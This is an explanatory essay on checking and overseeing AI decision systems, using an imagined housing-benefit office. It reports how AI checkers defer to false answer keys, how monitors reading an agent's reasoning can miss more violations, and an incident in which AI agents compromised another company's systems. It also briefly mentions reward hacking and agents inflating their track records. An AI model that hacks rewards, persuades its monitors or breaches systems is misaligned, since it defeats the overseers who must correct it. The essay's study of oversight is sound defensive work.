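| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 34% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 54% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% |
| Fable 5 | 73% | 96% |

DeepSeek's model caught nearly every error because it rejected nearly everything. The two best checkers were useful, but still missed about a quarter of the faulty solutions. (Kimi K3 ran with little thinking time to save money, so its result understates what it can do.)

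Flagging a solution as faulty is also easier than finding the fault. On average, the eight checkers named the correct first false step in only 26% of the faulty solutions. Some of these were lucky guesses, and after correcting for them, the checkers' performance was about a fifth of the way from random guessing to perfect. When Yeadon and colleagues looked only at the 19 solutions where the fault was clearest, the checkers named the correct step in 38%.

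### When the checker knows the answer

Many tests of automated checkers give the checker the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues asked whether this helps the checker examine the reasoning or only lets it compare conclusions.

The checkers received different information in each condition. In one, they got the correct answer with a warning that it might be wrong. In another, they were told that the answer was correct and reminded that faulty reasoning can still lead to a right answer. In a third, each checker saw its own earlier verdict, then the answer, and could revise the verdict. A separate test showed the solution one step at a time and hid the later steps.

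| What the checker had | Balanced accuracy | First false step found |
|---|---|---|
| The solution, one step at a time | 61.4% | 19.6% |
| The whole solution | 63.7% | 26.1% |
| The whole solution and an unconfirmed answer | 71.2% | 29.1% |
| The whole solution and a confirmed answer | 79.6% | 37.9% |
| The confirmed answer, after giving a first verdict | 78.3% | 41.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two percentages in the previous table, so random guessing scores 50%.

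The confirmed answer produced a large gain, but almost all of it came from solutions with wrong answers. On those, the share of errors the checkers flagged rose by 30 percentage points, and every checker flagged at least 86%. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the share fell from about 52% to 44%. With so few cases, that fall could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. A program that only compared final answers would have missed all 24, yet its balanced accuracy would have been 88.8%, higher than the checkers' average.

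For the housing office, this means a checker given the right decision could score very well in a test and still miss the postcode system's bad reasons whenever the system's approval happened to be correct.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the checkers 82 solutions with wrong answers and presented each wrong answer as the correct one. The checkers' flagging rate was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. The rate also fell for better checkers, from 83% with no answer to 19% with the false one for Fable 5, and from 84% to 27% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

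In 177 cases, a checker found the exact faulty step by itself and was later given the true answer and, separately, a false one. It passed the solution in two of these cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the false one, so the false answer overrode a correct diagnosis more than half the time.

Yeadon and colleagues also took 50 faultless solutions and told the checker that another model's wrong answer was the correct one. The share flagged as faulty rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, the checker blamed a correct step in the middle of the reasoning, rather than only reporting that the conclusion disagreed with the answer it was given.

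Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the answer isn't foolish, because the checkers had been told to treat it as correct. But the test then measures two abilities at once. The researchers recommend also running checkers without the answer, and reporting separately how they do when the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. Real answer keys can cause the same problem, because some are wrong. Even a good key isn't always enough, as Li and colleagues found when their jury of models passed most of the incorrect security analyses.

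The one-step-at-a-time result matters for systems that act, because a checker that has to stop a payment before it leaves the account can't wait to see the rest of the trace. A single false alarm at any step counted against the whole solution, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of not seeing later steps. Even so, scores from tests on finished traces probably overstate how well a checker would work live.

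These were also ordinary physics mistakes, not deliberate attempts to get an error past a checker, so the results can't be used to predict how often such attempts would succeed.

### Does a monitor do better with the reasoning?

Developers typically use another advanced model to review AI agents' actions on long tasks and the reasoning text behind them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). This monitor checks more for bad behaviour, such as opening files without permission, than for errors in an argument.

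OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that reading a model's reasoning often helps. The paper's 13 evaluations cover 24 environments, but not all involve misbehaviour. Some test whether the reasoning reveals a planted influence on the answer, and others test whether it includes the steps a task requires. A model could do well on both and still leave a harmful plan out of its reasoning.

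In a real incident in 2026, OpenAI agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's later analysis indicated that a monitor of the agents' reasoning would have detected the first suspicious activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This analysis of a single incident gives little idea of how many false alarms the monitor would have raised on ordinary days.

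But showing a checker the reasoning can also make it miss more violations. When the UK institute had GPT-6.2 Astra monitor GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation, the monitor missed 19% of violations when shown actions alone and 51% when also shown the full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Exame adds that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of cases or explain why the monitor did worse. The agent's justifications may have persuaded the monitor, or the extra text may have distracted it from the action that mattered. If persuasion was the cause, the monitor failed much as Bansal and colleagues' participants did when an explanation made wrong advice easier to accept.

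A developer could use two monitors, one that reads only the actions and one that also reads the reasoning, and have a person look into anything that either flags. On the institute's cases, this arrangement would have missed at most 19% of violations. It would also have given that person at least as many false alarms to review as either monitor alone.

The wording of the monitor's task also matters. Yan and colleagues tested monitors on 15,971 pieces of reasoning, using specific and general questions. A specific question might ask whether a certain authority's opinion moved the model towards answer B, while the general version asks whether the model gave in to outside pressure. Their score multiplies the share of real cases a monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so flipping a coin scores 25 out of 100.

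The highest average among general-purpose models, across eleven kinds of behaviour, was 68 with specific questions and 55 with general ones. Grok 4.6's score on giving in to pressure fell from 76 to 35, but GPT-5.6 Luna did better on deception with the general question. OwlSight, a small model that Yan and colleagues trained on both kinds of question, fell only from 70 to 67 on average.

OwlSight reads long reasoning in overlapping sections, scores each one, and averages the two highest scores, so that pages of harmless text don't hide one suspicious passage. It still did poorly on some important tasks. On reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how people score its work, it scored 18 with specific questions and 41 with general ones.

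Some of these scores also call for more caution. When the model's final output didn't show whether a behaviour had occurred, Yan and colleagues based the correct label on the reasoning itself. A monitor can match these labels perfectly and still miss an influence that the model never wrote down.

In the housing office, a good monitor might do well at answering a specific question such as "Did the postcode affect this decision?" if the reasoning mentions postcodes. A general question about unfair influences covers more possibilities, but the monitor would probably answer it less reliably.

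### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the housing system gets 100 claims wrong, and each of two checkers misses an error with a probability of 20%. If their misses are independent, about 4 errors will get past both. But if half of the errors come from an unusual payslip layout that both checkers misread in the same way as the system, at least 50 will get past both.

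| Wrong decisions that get through, out of 100 | One checker | Two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers err independently | 20 | 4 |
| Checkers share the system's misreading in half the cases | 60 | 52 |

A second checker catches most of the errors the first one misses if the two make mistakes independently, but very few if both tend to miss the same ones. In that case, two approvals give the office more confidence than they should.

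Models from the same company may share training data and methods, so there is good reason to expect them to make some of the same mistakes. The UK institute raised this risk about its own tests, in which the agent and the monitor were both OpenAI models. Exame reports that OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, and that the institute thought this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

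There is little direct evidence on how well models check solutions from their own family. Two of Yeadon and colleagues' checkers belonged to the same family as a model that had written some of the solutions. Without the answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of catching errors was 8 points lower on its own solutions than on the others, but with the answer it was 9 points higher. The difference for Fable 5 on solutions by Claude Opus 4.7 also changed direction when the answer was provided. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the test could have detected only a gap of about 20 points or more.

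The study's labels could have missed some errors, because GPT-5.5 wrote a third of the solutions and also helped label all of them. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements. In the other 63, an error that GPT-5.5 doesn't detect could have gone unlabelled, especially if Claude, the other model involved, didn't detect it either.

Using a checker model from another company should reduce shared mistakes, but it can't supply information missing from the trace. If the housing system writes "income 1,800" but the rules count gross income, which is 2,150, a checker from any company will find that 1,800 is below the 2,000 limit. A checker that also opens the payslip might notice the 2,150. One that gets the family's gross income from the tax office doesn't need to read the payslip, so it can't repeat the system's misreading.

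However, the outside record has to be right. If the tax office's figure is a year old, a checker that treats it as certain could reject a correct approval and might even flag a sound step as faulty.

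## Handing over operation while keeping quality control

No checker catches every error, so an organisation that lets a system make decisions needs a way to find and correct the ones that get through. It also has to do this without a person deciding every case, or it gains little from handing over the work.

In a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, Zhu, Lu and Ding divide the work between two kinds of agency. The AI system has operative agency, the capacity to carry out the task. People have evaluative agency, the capacity to verify the result, steer the system and substitute their own decision. *AI human oversight*, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a doctor who checks whether a system's reasons for a diagnosis fit medical standards and whether the treatment suits the patient, without redoing the diagnosis.

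The division resembles the one between operational and quality control, except that agency is the ability to do something, rather than the authority that control gives. For example, a caseworker may have the authority to overturn decisions but be unable to tell which ones to overturn.

Zhu and colleagues think evaluators can judge a model's explanation by whether it fits outside criteria and what experts know. They consider this enough, and often better than looking at how the model works internally. They call this "external reasoning faithfulness", but it is closer to soundness, because it concerns whether the explanation holds up, not whether it describes what produced the answer. That standard is reasonable only for decisions that somebody checks.

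### Control by people who don't make each decision

The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) applies these conditions to AI systems in general.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not humidity. The council pays the benefit because a family's income is low, so the decision should change when the income crosses the limit but not when only the postcode changes. The rationalising system does not meet this condition, however good its written reasons are.

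The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand it well enough, technically and morally, to answer for what it does. "Tracing" here means following the system's conduct back to such a person, not recording its reasoning. An office could store a perfect derivation tree for every claim and still fail the condition because the only employee who understood the rules has retired.

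Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hiring system that scores video interviews by the candidates' facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer chooses the pass mark but gets no explanation of the scores. It can therefore control how many candidates pass, but has very little control over the reasons they pass.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that for a busy agent such approval would defeat the purpose of using it. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. The agent saves her little time if she approves every reply, but if she only looks at overall patterns, she may learn too late that it has been sharing unpublished work.

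One proposal is that a person who hands over operation to an AI agent should write down in advance the rules, limits and values it must follow, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises these instructions. A human assistant would pick up many of her priorities from training and conversation, but she can't rely on an agent to do so. The arrangement can fail if she specifies the wrong thing, if the agent's version of her instructions differs from what she meant, if it doesn't comply, or if her inspection misses the problem.

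Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes between steering an agent beforehand, monitoring it while it works and auditing it afterwards. It describes all three as necessary.

### What a decision record must contain

An audit is limited by the records it starts from. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, points out that many logs contain enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge it. Running the rationalising system again on the same application will produce the same approval without showing whether it was justified.

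Solozobov gives the example of a payment with a fraud score of 0.72 that goes through because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, investigators need to know whether the score was wrong or the threshold was unsuitable for that kind of payment. The record therefore has to include the threshold and the reasons for it.

Solozobov's format has six parts, shown here with entries the housing office might make:

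| Part of the record | Entry for the Ash claim |
|---|---|
| Context | The application and payslip as they stood on the day |
| Logic | The version of the rules or model, and the steps from the income to the approval |
| Boundaries with other systems | Which program read the payslip and which one received the payment order |
| Signs of quality | The payslip was legible and showed only one income figure |
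| Human override | Whether a caseworker changed the decision, who it was, and why |
| Time | When each step happened, with a seal that would reveal later changes |

Solozobov judges that a rule engine supplies five of the six parts almost automatically, while a group of AI agents supplies none in full, because the decision and the evidence are scattered among the agents. He based this on an analysis of his own format and did not test it on working systems. He also concedes that the record can't show whether a person considered a decision carefully or made it only as a formality.

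Lumbroso asks for an account of what else the system could have chosen, which this format doesn't clearly require. For consequential choices, Lumbroso's own format lists the options, the recommendation and who made it, the rationale, the level of confidence and the reasons for it, and a "falsifier", meaning the finding or change that would lead to a different choice.

Suppose a self-employed applicant's bank statement includes 600 from the sale of a car, and the rules exclude money from selling possessions. The options are to count the 600 and refuse, leave it out and approve, or ask the applicant. The system recommends approval because a receipt shows the sale. Its confidence is moderate because it has seen only one month of statements. The falsifier is that the applicant sells cars regularly, which would make the 600 business income. A caseworker who knows that the applicant sells cars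 for a living can see at once that the decision needs another look.

People often fill in the last part badly. When Lumbroso audited ten falsifiers written during real work, all ten described the consequences of a mistake instead of the evidence that would reveal one. The housing equivalent would be "if this is wrong, we will have to recover 400 a month". Even if true, that doesn't help anyone decide whether to refuse the claim.

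### Can a second reader predict the decision?

Lumbroso ranks reasons by how much examination they allow. A legible reason is one that another person can read and assess, such as "the income is low enough". A contestable reason also includes the condition that would overturn it, such as "the income is 1,800, and the claim fails at 2,000 or more". A verifiable reason can be checked against what the system does.

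Lumbroso proposes a two-part test of the decision record. First, a person or model that had no role in the decision reads only the record, predicts whether a particular change in the case would change the outcome, and identifies which part of the record supports the prediction. Then someone runs the same version of the model that made the decision twice from the beginning, once on the original case and once on the changed one, without showing it the record. The prediction is right if it matches the difference between the two runs.

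The second part is needed because a system could learn to write records that sound predictable. Suppose both the rule system and the rationalising system recorded "income 1,800, limit 2,000, refuse at 2,000 or more" for a family from the favoured postcode:

| Change to the application | Prediction from the record | Rule system | Rationalising system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to 2,300 | Refuse | Refuses | Approves |
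| Postcode changes to a richer area | Approve | Approves | Refuses |
| Typeface changes | Approve | Approves | Approves |

The third change is a control, since it shouldn't affect either system. The first two distinguish the systems without anyone looking inside the model.

A mismatch can occur even when the record is true, because the model may give different answers on identical runs or the new run may lack information that the original one had. Lumbroso therefore treats a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and recommends repeated runs when a model's behaviour varies. The decision can still be wrong when the record matches the behaviour. For example, if a clerk typed the wrong income, the rule system's record would predict its behaviour perfectly. The test also depends on someone thinking to change the relevant input, such as the postcode.

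The test is intended for periodic audits, not for every decision. Lumbroso hasn't yet run it, even on the paper's own worked example, so it's unknown how often records that look good would fail.

### Discretion without recorded reasons in Virginia

Lumbroso's example of failed oversight comes from *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), which studied a risk score that Virginia introduced for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies. If the score was low, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, but the judge was free to ignore the recommendation.

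Virginia required written reasons only for sentences outside its guidelines. It had widened the guidelines for these defendants so that judges complied whether they followed the recommendation or ignored it, and they didn't have to explain either choice. The state published annual compliance figures, but readers couldn't learn from them why any judge had followed or ignored the recommendation.

Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences for higher ones, but they departed from the scores systematically. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that judges were lenient to young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

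They also found that among defendants with the same score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than White defendants. The score itself was ten percentage points less likely to class Black defendants as low-risk than White defendants for whom the guidelines recommended the same sentence. An audit of the software could have found the second disparity but not the first, which arose from how judges used their discretion. The study doesn't establish that introducing the score widened the sentencing gap.

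Lumbroso acknowledges that requiring reasons might not have narrowed the gap, because a judge can write a justification after deciding on other grounds. Lumbroso argues only that a reviewer would have had something to examine in each case. Courts already impose such a duty elsewhere. In 1980, New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the judge hadn't explained how he estimated the sum he awarded.

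The housing office should record its caseworkers' overrides as carefully as it records the system's decisions. If caseworkers overturn wrong refusals more readily for some families than for others, that difference won't appear in the system's own records.

### How many decisions to review

A caseworker who no longer decides every claim can review a random sample. Let $p$ be the share of decisions with a fault, $s$ the checker's sensitivity (the chance that the checker notices a fault when there is one) and $n$ the number of reviews. Each review finds a fault with probability $ps$, so

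$$P(\text{at least one fault found})=1-(1-ps)^n$$

If 1% of decisions are faulty, the results are:

| Checker's sensitivity | Chance that 300 reviews find a fault | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 60% | 84% | 498 |
| 20% | 45% | 1,497 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

The last row describes a caseworker who looks for the postcode's influence in the rationalising system's text alone.

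Sensitivity also affects what the office can conclude when it finds no faults. If it finds none in 300 reviews using a checker that catches every fault, it can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. If the checker catches only 60% of faults, the office can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.7%.

The office can estimate sensitivity by planting wrong decisions in the review queue. If the caseworkers catch 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46%, which would require 650 reviews, to 72%, which would require 415. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Still, few organisations seem to measure sensitivity. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) says that developers often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the person verifies, what they see or how anyone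 tracks their accuracy.

The formula assumes a random sample. It is best to draw the sample after the system has decided, so nobody can give the chosen claims special treatment. It also helps if the caseworker works out the claim from the payslip before seeing the system's answer.

Sampling is much better at measuring errors than at correcting them. If the office handles 10,000 claims a year and 1% are wrong, 300 perfect reviews will find about three of the 100 wrong decisions. The other families, about 97 of them, will still have wrong decisions unless the office uses those three to search for more. For example, if one error came from an unusual payslip layout, staff can recheck every claim with that layout.

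### Rare and severe cases

Suppose, as before, that ten of the 10,000 claims come from families about to lose their homes, and that the system gets one of those ten wrong. For that kind of error $p$ is 0.01%, so 300 random reviews have about a 3% chance of finding it, even with a perfect checker. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 reviews, three times the number of claims the office receives in a year.

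The office could instead have a caseworker check all ten urgent claims before the decisions take effect, so it wouldn't have to assume that the system handles them reliably. That would leave 290 of the 300 reviews for the random sample, and the chance of detecting a general fault rate of 1% would fall only from 95.1% to 94.6%.

Targeted review works only for cases that the office can recognise. A letter may mention an eviction date in its last paragraph, and if the system misses it, the claim will go through as an ordinary one. Reviewing claims where the system reports low confidence has a similar weakness, because it misses errors made with high confidence. This is a reason to keep the random sample alongside the targeted one.

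Refusals also deserve extra reviews, since wrong ones can easily go unnoticed. But the office should estimate its overall fault rate from the random reviews alone. The extra reviews cover groups it chose because it expected more faults or worse consequences, so including them would make the estimate misleading.

### Widening, narrowing and withdrawing authority

The reviews' findings should determine how much the system is allowed to do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes graduated authority for AI agents. An agent with little record of good work gets tight limits, such as a cap on transaction value and compulsory human checks, while one with a strong record works with little intervention.

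The right limits also depend on the task. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents keep standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, an agent would get permission only for the current task and only until it ends, with human approval where appropriate. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) would limit AI to a purely supporting role in the riskiest work, such as surgery. An office can use the task's risk to set the maximum authority a system may ever have, and the system's record to decide how much of that authority it has now.

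At the housing office, the levels might be:

| Level | The system may | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommend a decision | Decide every claim |
| 2 | Approve ordinary claims | Decide possible refusals and urgent claims, and review a random sample |
| 3 | Approve and refuse ordinary claims | Decide urgent claims, and review a random sample plus extra refusals |

Approvals come first because the office can recover most of the money from a wrong approval, while a family may lose its home over a wrong refusal. There is no fourth level, so urgent claims stay with caseworkers however well the system handles the others.

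The office then needs a rule for moving systems between levels. Suppose it reviews 300 random decisions every quarter with a perfect checker and demotes a system by one level after a single fault. Each quarter, it would have a 95% chance of demoting a poor system with a fault rate of 1%, but also a 26% chance of demoting a good system with a fault rate of 0.1%. If the office waits for three faults, it will almost never demote the good system, but it will fail to demote the poor one 42% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to investigate and block any promotion after one fault, and to demote the system after three ordinary faults or one severe fault.

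The poor system has only a 5% chance of a clean quarter, but if the office keeps testing it and promotes it after the first clean one, it has about a one in three chance of promotion within two years. The office should therefore count all recent quarters, not just the best. It should also count only similar work, because an agent could build up its reputation by accepting only easy tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues warn. A clean record on single payslips is little evidence about self-employed applicants with 60 pages of bank statements. If the system changes, it needs new evidence to keep its level.

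Some problems need a response before the next quarterly sample. Tomašev and colleagues suggest automatic circuit breakers that cancel an agent's permissions as soon as its record suddenly worsens or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour. Any other agents it had passed work to would also lose their permissions. This framework hasn't been tested, so it is unclear how often the breakers would trip without good reason.

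Withdrawing authority also requires people who can take over. If a claim takes half an hour by hand, 10,000 claims would keep roughly three full-time caseworkers busy for a year. An office that has kept only one reviewer can't realistically suspend the system, even if its rules allow it. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that people who stop doing routine work will lose the skill to judge it, and suggest giving them some tasks that the system could have done. The claims that caseworkers work out from scratch for the random sample would also give them this practice.

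### How people supervise coding agents

The best data on supervision in practice come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each action to watching and intervening, much as an office would at the higher levels. The figures don't show whether they intervened at the right moments.

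User approvals appear to be a weak check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people may do better on their own projects.

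If reviewers catch only 13.6% of faults, an office would need about 2,200 reviews, rather than 299, for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault when 1% of files are faulty. Checking a benefit claim is different work from approving a command, but the drop over a session suggests that a reviewer is less likely to catch a fault in the hundredth file of the day than in the first.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but they also let people judge the work's purpose and approach before it starts. This supports asking people to make fewer, larger judgements. Tomašev and colleagues likewise recommend letting low-risk steps pass without interruption and requiring more effort from the reviewer, such as a written justification, when stakes or uncertainty are high.

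Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for benefits. Such a system must be able to log events automatically, and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. The organisation must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training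 and authority.

Under the Act, these duties were originally to apply to benefit systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so an office planning a system has to confirm which date is in force. Baum and colleagues think that setting rules in advance and inspecting afterwards can arguably count as oversight under Article 14.

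Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on what information people can request about such decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated check rated her credit as too poor.

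The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough. It could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to Lumbroso's reversal condition. For the housing office, that could mean telling a refused family that it would have qualified with an income below 2,000. But the explanation has to match what was actually applied, so if the office refused the family because of its postcode, the income explanation would be untrue, however clear and concise it was.

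### Blame without control

Critics object that human oversight often leaves people blamed for decisions they can't control. Tomašev and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which a person with no meaningful control over an outcome is there to absorb the liability. Legal duties alone don't prevent this. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that regulation can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should.

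Whether the objection applies to a particular job depends partly on how many decisions a person has to sign and how long each takes to check. Suppose a caseworker has to sign 400 decisions a day and a proper check takes five minutes. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the caseworker can check 90. If the office blames them for an error in one of the other 310, it is blaming them for something they had no time to prevent.

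Overseers need more than time. Langer (2026), reporting on a seminar about human oversight, lists four things that an effective overseer needs: access to the relevant knowledge, the power to change the outcome, self-control and fitting intentions. A caseworker who sees only the system's summary lacks access to the relevant knowledge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can see into the loop independently. If a caseworker needs a manager's permission to overturn a refusal and rarely gets it, they don't have the power to change the outcome.

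Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would therefore match a person's responsibility to their ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, the objection succeeds against the office that demands 400 signatures. It is much weaker against an office that gives a caseworker 60 sampled claims a day, the original documents, and the power to suspend automatic approvals. That caseworker can fairly be held responsible for the quality of those 60 reviews, but not for the claims outside the sample.

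Somebody still has to answer for the wrong decisions, and Baum and colleagues assign this to the person who set the terms on which the system works. Under what they call strict moral answerability, this person owes an account to those affected, even after doing nothing wrong, because he or she had the chance to take precautions. At the housing office, this would be the manager who decided how many claims to review and what fault rate to accept. If the manager accepted a 1% fault rate on 10,000 claims, the 100 wrong decisions were foreseeable.

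A manager can also lack control. The supplier may refuse to let the office rerun old claims, or senior officials may have bought the system and cut the caseworkers before the manager arrived. Responsibility then belongs to those higher up who could have insisted on better terms or declined to use the system.

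## Staying reliable as the system is extended

A manager who accepts a fault rate of 1% accepts it for the system as it is now. But the rate can rise if the office gives the system longer cases, the council changes its rules, or the supplier replaces the model.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the system has to classify each of the 100 payments on a self-employed applicant's bank statement as income or not, and a single error makes the income total wrong. If it is right about each payment 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it classifies all 100 correctly is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

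The office could have the system classify each payment three times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong, which happens on about 0.03% of payments. The chance of getting all 100 right rises to about 97%.

As with a second checker, the extra attempts help only if they make different mistakes. If a bank labels refunds in a way that looks like wages, all three attempts may misread the same line. In the table, each attempt is 99% accurate, and only the share of its errors common to all three varies.

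| Share of errors common to all three attempts | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| One in ten | 88% |
| Half | 60% |
| All | 37% |

More votes can't fix this. If half the errors are shared, the chance stays below 61% however many attempts the office pays for.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took voting much further, using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models had usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

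Meyerson and colleagues split the task into the smallest possible steps, with each call to the model making one move. Each call received a written strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier moves. It returned the next move and the new position, which the next call used as its starting point.

For each move, they sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. They also discarded any answer that ran over 750 tokens or broke the required format, because early trials suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong in such answers.

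If the model makes the right move with probability $p$, the required lead is $k$ votes and there are $s$ steps, the chance of a perfect run is

$$P=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

The calculation assumes independent errors and only one competing wrong answer at each step. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing the puzzle, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs slightly more votes per step.

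Small steps also make voting practical. Two attempts often match exactly on a single move but rarely on a long sequence, so the number of attempts needed to reach agreement rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The system solved the puzzle without error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no special training for reasoning. The run took more than three million calls because every move needed at least three votes.

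Shared errors appeared even in this uniform task. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps when they allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers removed some of the overlap, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason.

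The result is strong evidence that voting can make a model follow known instructions very reliably, but much weaker evidence about open-ended decisions. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. Every position had a known correct move, which let them measure the error rate beforehand and use it to set how many votes ahead an answer had to be to win. They describe this as testing execution rather than insight, and report only preliminary experiments in which models also choose how to split the task.

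A housing claim may not meet these conditions. Two assessments of whether a payment was a gift may agree in substance but use different words, so someone has to decide whether they count as the same vote. More seriously, voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. If the model picks the right income figure from an unusual payslip 40% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong one, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its chance of being right to 23%.

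### Equal accuracy, unequal reliability

Voting also affects two equally accurate systems differently. Suppose system A is always right on 80% of claims and always wrong on the rest, while system B gets each claim right in four runs out of five. Taking the majority of three independent runs would raise B's accuracy from 80% to about 90% and leave A's at 80%. But A fails on the same claims every time, so staff can find out which ones it gets wrong and send those to a caseworker.

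Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measures that separate such systems. For outcome consistency, they run each task several times. If a share $q$ of the runs succeeds, the task's score is equivalent to

$$1-4q(1-q)$$

The overall measure is the average across tasks, so system A scores 1 and system B scores 0.36. The postcode system would score very high. A system that is wrong every time also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

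Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones. The researchers made tools fail, renamed and reordered data fields, and reworded instructions without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan".

Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. It requires both calibration and discrimination. If a system is right on 80% of claims and reports 80% confidence on all of them, its confidence is well calibrated on average. But that confidence doesn't help a caseworker choose which claims to review, because it is the same for the right ones and the wrong ones.

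Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, running each task five times. The models were released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web. The other has 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA.

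Progress was uneven, which the average doesn't show. Calibration improved clearly in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA didn't, and it got worse in some of the newest ones. Most models handled failing tools and renamed fields well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

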